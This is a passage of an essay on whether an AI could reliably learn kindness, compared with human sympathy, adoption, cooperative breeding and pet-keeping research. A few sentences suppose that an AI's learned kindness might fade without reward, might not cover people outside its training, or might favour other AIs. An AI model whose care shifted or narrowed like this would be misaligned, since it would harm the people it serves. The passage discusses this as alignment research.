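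Byrnes is confident about the detectors but much less so about the compassion circuit, which he calls speculative and oversimplified at best and cannot yet locate exactly in the brain. The proposal would still explain why people care for pets. He describes the brainstem's face detector as responding to little more than three dark blobs in an inverted triangle, which a dog's eyes and nose would match. Once a dog has triggered the detector, its whimpers and wagging tail could affect its owner's feelings through a circuit that evolved for dealing with people.

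*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes such drives from desires. A drive comes from the steering part of the brain, while a desire attaches to a learned idea, such as world peace or a nap, because that idea was active just before a reward. Byrnes argues that desires last only as long as they keep predicting reward. Someone who returns to a favourite activity and finds it entirely miserable might try it once more, but probably not ten more times.

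Byrnes and Pope both expect the girl to go on loving dogs. Their real disagreement is about what sustains that love. Pope stresses that the love, once learned, shapes her later choices and so helps to preserve itself, while on Byrnes's account it would fade if dogs stopped setting off her innate drives. The difference hardly shows in ordinary life, because dogs stay rewarding. It would matter for an AI that learned kindness from its makers' rewards and then kept learning in a setting where nobody rewarded kindness. Byrnes's worry applies much less to a model whose parameters stay fixed after training, because such a model cannot unlearn anything.

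Even a working drive would need other drives to balance it. Byrnes points out that wanting other people to be happy gives a person some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. People mostly don't want to do that, which he attributes to a separate drive for approval that makes them care what the other person would think of them. Someone who sympathises without paying close attention may also give others what he would enjoy himself, such as a birthday hat for a dog.

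### Puppies, goslings and lambs

Byrnes uses goslings to illustrate how an innate circuit might learn which individual to attach to. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object nearby, almost always its mother, and follows it from then on. A gosling in an experimenter's care may fix on a boot or a box instead. Byrnes suggests that a detector in the gosling's brain learns what "mother" looks like in those few hours and then stops learning.

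One reader of that account pointed out that a human parent's "my kid" detector could not stop updating so soon, since babies grow and change. Another suggested that if you spend most of your waking hours with a cute animal, such as a puppy or baby rabbit, your brainstem will readily classify it as your child. Together, the two comments would explain why people still dote on a fourteen-year-old dog, which baby schema alone does not explain. The detector would have classified the puppy as a child and then kept updating as the dog aged. The same would apply to an adopted child who grows into a teenager. However, neither reader offered any experiment, and brain imaging of mothers looking at their children and their dogs shows only partial overlap.

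People respond to many cues in a child and still grow attached to puppies. Sheep are much more selective. Ewes in a flock give birth at about the same time, but each will nurse only her own lamb, the psychologist Stephanie Preston told Discover, probably because mothers who wasted milk on others left fewer descendants. So the number of cues may matter less than how much each kind of mistake harmed reproduction. A ewe surrounded by other ewes' lambs had to recognise her own. Human ancestors shared the care of children, so warming to the wrong baby probably did them much less harm.

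Byrnes judges mistakes in sympathy by a moral standard. By that standard, people are mistaken when they fail to sympathize with someone who deserves it, such as a slave, or sympathize with something that doesn't, such as a teddy bear. A dog can suffer, so an owner's sympathy for it may be sound by this standard even if it doesn't help the owner pass on genes.

### People who love dogs and eat pigs

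Most people who adore dogs accept factory farming, and this is the fact hardest to reconcile with Pope's prediction. A reader raised a more general form of the objection with Byrnes, arguing that human kindness seems to weaken as creatures become less like us. People factory-farm mammals by the billion without much distress, and hardly anyone worries about microbes. The reader suggested that an AI with a copy of our social instincts might therefore be kind mainly to other AIs.

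Byrnes doubted that similarity explains the pattern. Dogs can be kind to goats, and he thinks people are fond of elephants because of their faces and the way they move. He added that designers could choose what triggers an AI's sympathy, and could even build one that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting. That is a fair answer to the worry about similarity, but designers would still have to choose well. Byrnes thinks an AI that felt great compassion for teddy bears or microbes would be a serious failure too.

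The objection does more damage to Pope's chosen test. People breed pigs in huge numbers rather than erasing them, so a species can thrive under human power while most of its members live badly. Pope says the dog lover would not want dogs to suffer greatly, and he is probably right, but nothing in the story extends that concern to an animal the person knows only as food. Shard theory predicts this limit, because the girl's rewards came from dogs and the influence they left behind is about dogs. The theory holds up fairly well as psychology but is less reassuring about AI. A system that learned to care about the people in its training might have no particular concern for people in situations that its training never covered.

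Sympathy can even encourage neglect. Byrnes notes that another creature's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so a person can get relief by helping or by looking away. People also persuade themselves that the sufferer doesn't matter much, or is doing fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking, and suggests that they do so partly because people enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate. Factory farms are easy to look away from. Top-down influences of the kind that shard theory neglects may sometimes counteract this tendency, as when someone gives up pork on principle without ever having met a pig.

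## What studies of adoption and pet-keeping show

Both sides of the argument about AI tend to assume that loving an adopted child or a dog does not increase a person's genetic success. If that is wrong, such love may not be an instinct that missed its purpose. The assumption is easier to check in other animals than in people, because biologists can sometimes count the young that an adopter saves or loses.

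### Adoption in other animals

Biologists have recorded adoption in dozens of mammal species. *Infant adoptions in wild bonnet macaques (Macaca radiata)* (Anand, Balakrishna et al., 2022) lists the usual explanations. The orphan may be a relative, so saving it spreads genes it shares with the adopter (kin selection). A young female may be practising for her own offspring. The infant may grow up to be an ally, or caring for it may win the adopter friends or mates. The care may also be misdirected and bring the adopter nothing. In the study, members of two groups in southern India adopted five orphans, one of which survived. It is hard to choose between the explanations in these cases because nobody knew which monkeys were related.

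Red squirrels in the Yukon are a much clearer case. They live alone on territories they defend all year, so an adopter cannot be seeking company or rank. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) reports that relatives made all five adoptions recorded in 19 years and 2,230 litters. Each orphan had two to four nursing females living close enough to adopt it, only one of them kin, and all five adopters would have been relatives by chance about 1 per cent of the time. In another 29 litters, the mother died with a nursing female nearby and no one adopted, but only two of those litters had kin within reach.

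Gorrell and colleagues then put numbers into Hamilton's rule. Pups in bigger litters are less likely to live until spring, so taking in an orphan costs a female some of her own young. If *P*(*x*) is each pup's chance of survival in a litter of *x*, then

*c* = 0.5 × *x* × [*P*(*x*) − *P*(*x* + 1)] and *b* = *P*(*x* + 1)

where 0.5 is the female's relatedness to her own pups. Two of the adopters had just lost their litters. For them *x* was zero and so was the cost, and a pup alone in the nest had about a 35 per cent chance of survival. An adopter related to the orphan by 0.125 therefore gained 0.125 × 0.35, or about 0.044. Two other adopters with the same relatedness already had two pups each, and they gained only 0.0002. The two females that had an orphaned relative nearby but didn't adopt it had three pups each, and would have lost 0.022.

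The rule correctly predicts all seven decisions, although one gain was only 0.0002, which is negligible. The two females with empty nests would have gained more by adopting two orphans, but each adopted one, and the researchers could not confirm that a second was still alive. The squirrels also do not seem to recognise related pups, since foster pups grew as fast as the female's own when experimenters moved pups between nests. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that a female relies on having known the dead mother, which would mean that even this adoption depends on a proxy for relatedness.

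Eastern grey kangaroos adopt more often, with less apparent benefit. King, Forsyth and colleagues followed 326 young in a national park in Victoria and found that 11 had moved to another female (*Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, 2015). Relatedness between adopter and young averaged −0.03, about the level expected between unrelated animals. Only one adopter was a young first-time mother, so practice at mothering is an unlikely motive. Adopted young survived no better than others. Four of the adoptions were swaps between two pairs of mothers, but at least three other adopters lost their own young.

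King and colleagues suspect that adoptions happen when something frightens the group. A female kangaroo normally sniffs a youngster before letting it into her pouch, but in a panic she may let in whichever one arrives first, and it then takes on her smell. Adoptions were more common in years when many females had large young in the pouch, as expected if this explanation is right. The females adopted none of the 12 older orphans in the study and were mostly aggressive towards them. Such adoptions are misdirected care in the strict sense, but they are a poor model of human adoption because adoptive parents know whose child they are raising.

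Bonobos probably also know when an infant is not their own, since they recognise the members of their group. *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group* (Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues, 2021) describes two such adoptions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Marie, aged about 19, already had two dependent daughters when she began to carry and nurse Flora, who was two and a half. Chio was in her fifties and probably past menopause when she took in Ruby, aged three. DNA tests ruled out kinship through the mothers, though not through the fathers. Neither adopter needed practice at mothering. Female bonobos form alliances, so the infants might one day have been useful to them, though at Chio's age that benefit was a distant prospect.

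Tokuyama and colleagues put more weight on bonobos' strong attraction to infants and their tolerance of outsiders. Chio had earlier helped look after two infants whose mothers were in poor health, and in 2016 she carried a dead red-tailed monkey for more than a month. Such a broad response is closer to human pet-keeping than anything the squirrels did. Marie still favored her own offspring, however. Observers recorded her grooming her two daughters 83 times and Flora 13 times.

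A female's relationship with the mother may also lead her to adopt. Razik, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat*, put bats from sites up to 340 kilometres apart into one colony in Panama and filmed them for four months. Two females that had never met became close grooming partners, and one fed the other more than any other bat did. The female she fed gave birth and died 19 days later. By then the surviving partner, who had shown no sign of pregnancy, was producing milk for the pup. She then groomed it for an average of 52 seconds an hour, compared with at most four for any other young bat, and none of the 20 other females increased their care nearly as much. Vampire bats nurse for about nine months, so adoption demands a lot from the adopter. But this was a single case in captivity, and the adopter had previously spent almost two years in captivity.

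Male glassfrogs guard eggs that females lay on the undersides of leaves above streams. Valencia-Aguilar, Guayasamin and Prado (2021, *Alloparental care in glassfrogs*) stitched leaves carrying unrelated eggs into the territories of 24 males of two species in Ecuador. Twelve of the males, six from each species, already had eggs. In one species, all six tended the new clutch. In the other, three certainly did and two more probably did. The males that tended foster eggs spent as much time on them as on their own. All 12 males without eggs left within minutes.

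Females of some glassfrog species prefer males that already have eggs, so fostering might attract mates. This experiment does not support that idea, since three of the 12 males with eggs gained new clutches afterwards, compared with five of the 12 that moved away. A more likely explanation is that a father who cannot tell the clutches apart does best to tend all the eggs in his territory, because deserting his own by mistake would be a greater loss than the effort of wetting a few extra. Care for a stranger's young can therefore result from a rule that is beneficial on average, even when that care brings no benefit itself. The animal evidence weakens the simplest version of the warning about AI, which treats any care for unrelated young as proof that an instinct no longer serves the purpose it evolved for.

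### Stepchildren and adopted children

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson made the best-known case that human parents favor their genetic children. In a 1985 study of Hamilton, Ontario, they found that a preschool child living with a stepparent was about 40 times as likely to appear in child-abuse records as one living with both genetic parents. Abuse was rare in both kinds of home, so most stepparents could still be kind. Daly and Wilson explained the difference by kin selection and called the pattern "discriminative parental solicitude".

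If the lack of shared genes were the whole explanation, children adopted by two unrelated parents should do at least as badly. The sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell tested this in *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007), using a national survey of about 13,000 American households with a first-grader, 161 of them headed by two adoptive parents. They compared what parents invested in their children, including money, time and involvement with school. Adoptive parents invested more than parents in every other type of family, partly because they were older, richer and better educated. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, adoptive couples invested about as much as couples raising their genetic children.

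A stepfather usually takes on a child because he wants to live with its mother, and part of what he does for the child may be for her benefit. A couple who adopt, by contrast, want a child, often after years of failing to have one, and an agency has usually screened them first. Household surveys can also mislead about stepfathers, because they seldom track what a man gives to children who live elsewhere. Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster's (2001) study of men's spending included genetic children and stepchildren from former relationships as well as current ones.

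Comparing siblings within one home removes some of these difficulties. According to Fletcher (2016), about 2 per cent of American children are adopted, roughly half of them into families that also have biological children. Kyle Gibson studied such families in 2009 and expected, based on kin selection, that parents would favour their genetic children. Instead, parents had invested more in the adopted ones, especially in their education and personal needs. But more of the adopted children had been arrested, had received public assistance or had needed treatment for drug, alcohol or mental health problems. Gibson concluded that "the squeaky wheel gets the grease", meaning that parents gave more where a child needed more, which need not reflect a preference for adopted children.

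Pontikos (2009), in *parental investment on adopted children*, suggests three possible reasons for the adopted children's difficulties: bad experiences before adoption, the genetic background of children whose parents give them up, and a poorer match of temperament between parent and child. Only the last would be a problem with the adoptive relationship itself, and Gibson's results cannot show which of the three explains the difficulties.

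More recent research points the other way. In 2021 sociologists compared adopted and biological siblings using time diaries covering 1,152 American children and census survey data on 34,673. Because they compared children only within the same family, differences in what siblings share, such as their parents' income, could not affect the results. Parents spent less time each day with their adopted children, including less time one to one. The researchers used private schooling as a proxy for the money parents spent on each child. Nine in ten children lived in families that sent either all or none of their children to private school. In the remaining families, adopted children were less likely to go than their biological siblings.

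These results conflict less than they seem to. Hamilton, Cheng and Powell compared parents in different households, and people who adopt are unusual. Researchers compared 118 adoptive homes with the homes of the same children's birth families. The adoptive mothers parented less harshly and were less depressed, and income and education did not explain the difference in parenting. A very devoted couple might give an adopted child more than the average parent gives any child, and still give their biological child slightly more.

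The measures differ too. If a mother pays for her adopted son's therapy and spends her evenings reading to his younger sister, Gibson's measure would suggest she favors him, while a time diary would suggest she favors the sister. School fees are a crude measure of affection, especially if a state school offers better help for a child with special needs. The within-family figures are still the best evidence here that some preference for genetic children persists in families that chose to adopt. Adoption may also disadvantage the children already in the home. Fletcher found that boys from low-income families got less education if they had an adopted sibling, particularly one close in age, but boys from richer families did not.

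Adoption by strangers is also less typical of our species than these studies suggest. In *Adoption and Kinship in Oceania* (1980), the anthropologist Joan Silk reviewed Pacific island societies where adoption was common and found that most adopters were close relatives, such as grandparents, aunts and uncles. An aunt's relatedness to her niece is one quarter, so Hamilton's rule can favour adoption if the niece gains more than four times what the aunt loses in reproductive success. A modern couple who adopt a stranger's baby get no such genetic benefit. If they are infertile, though, they give up no children of their own, only the help they might otherwise have given nieces and nephews.

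Both readings in the argument about AI depend on the premise that people love particular children and not their own genes. The near-equal treatment of adopted children supports this premise, but the figures on stepfamilies are a reason not to be confident that such love will form wherever there is a child.

### Babies with many carers

Sarah Hrdy's account of cooperative breeding, set out most fully in *Mothers and Others* (2009), would make human tenderness towards other people's babies less surprising. Bonobo mothers in the population Tokuyama and colleagues studied give birth nearly five years apart on average. Women in foraging societies give birth about three or four years apart, even though human children take much longer to become independent, so a mother often has several dependent children at once. Hrdy argues that ancestral mothers could not have fed them all without help from grandmothers,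 older children, fathers and other members of the band.

Great ape mothers rarely let anyone else hold a newborn, while mothers in many foraging societies pass theirs round. Hrdy argues that, over time, this shared care favoured babies who were good at engaging adults other than their mothers, and adults who were ready to respond.

Judith Burkart and colleagues tested a related prediction in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014). They gave 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans, an apparatus that let one individual bring food within reach of the others but get none itself. The amount of care infants receive from individuals other than their mothers predicted a species' generosity far better than any other factor the researchers examined. Humans fitted this pattern, as did the small South American monkeys whose groups share the work of carrying infants.

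Fifteen species is a small sample, and moving a food tray for one's companions is quite different from raising a child. The bonobos also complicate the account, because their mothers do most of the rearing, yet Marie and Chio adopted outsiders. An attraction to infants may be older than shared care in our lineage, and cooperative breeding may have strengthened it later. Minding a neighbour's baby for an afternoon, which people in the bands Hrdy describes did constantly, also differs from taking sole charge of it for 18 years. If Hrdy's account is broadly right, it weakens the warning about AI, because selection would have favoured much of the breadth of human tenderness. It also gives little support to shard theory, because it attributes that breadth to an inherited response.

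### Why people keep pets

Pets are not close relatives of their owners, so kin selection cannot explain why people care for them. The psychologist John Archer proposed in *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997) that pets exploit responses that evolved for human relationships, especially those between parent and child. He compared pets to social parasites such as the cuckoo. James Serpell, who studies relations between people and animals, has considered the same comparison, though he also stresses the companionship that owners get in return.

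Dogs have features that fit Archer's proposal. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves for a 2019 paper. The dogs consistently had a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which the wolves lacked or had only in a slight form. Raising the inner eyebrow makes the eyes look larger and the face more childlike. If people have long preferred dogs that could do this, selection has shaped dogs to appeal to us. Dogs differ from cuckoos, however, in that most families can keep a dog and still raise children, whereas a cuckoo's hosts lose their whole brood.

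A simpler explanation is that affection for pets is a harmless by-product of people's readiness to respond to infants. Some animals resemble infants, and the occasional mistaken response has reduced human reproduction too little for selection to remove it. In parts of Amazonia, hunters who kill a monkey may bring its baby home, and women have been known to suckle it. These monkeys are wild and have not been bred to appeal to people, so an oversensitive response to infants explains the love they receive better than exploitation does.

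John Bradshaw and Elizabeth Paul raised a third possibility in *Could empathy for animals have been an adaptation in the evolution of Homo sapiens?* (2010). Caring well for a young animal might have shown others, including possible mates, that a woman would make a good mother, and empathy for animals could have helped people live alongside them and eventually domesticate them. This is plausible but hard to test. Dogs also hunt, guard and warn of danger, but people can get those benefits without ever stroking the dog.

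Luke Stoeckel and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 14 mothers and found only a partial overlap between their responses to their own child and their own dog. Each mother had a child aged between 2 and 10 and had owned a dog for at least two years. The mothers rated their child and dog as similarly pleasant to look at. Only the child activated a midbrain reward region rich in dopamine, a chemical messenger important to reward and attachment, while the dog produced more activity in a region that processes faces. This supports Archer's idea that pets engage parental responses, but not the idea that an owner's brain responds to a dog just as it does to a child. Because the study included only 14 mothers, all devoted enough to volunteer, it is weak evidence about people in general.

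Anthropologists find that the treatment of dogs varies across societies much more than one would expect if a dog's face were enough to make people care for it. Peter Gray and Sharon Young (2011) examined accounts of 60 societies in *Human–Pet Dynamics in Cross-Cultural Perspective*. Most had dogs, but fewer than half treated them as pets. Elsewhere dogs worked, scavenged or were eaten. Ethnographers may have overlooked some affection, but they would probably have noticed dogs sleeping in the house.

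Genes still seem to affect who wants a dog within a single society. Tove Fall and colleagues (2019) compared 35,035 pairs of Swedish twins and attributed 57 per cent of the variation in dog ownership among women, and 51 per cent among men, to genetic differences. These figures describe one country at one time, and learning could still play a large role, since a child who inherits a liking for animals may spend more time with them. The differences between societies support shard theory's claim that experience determines which creatures people come to love, but the twin study suggests that inheritance affects how readily that love develops.
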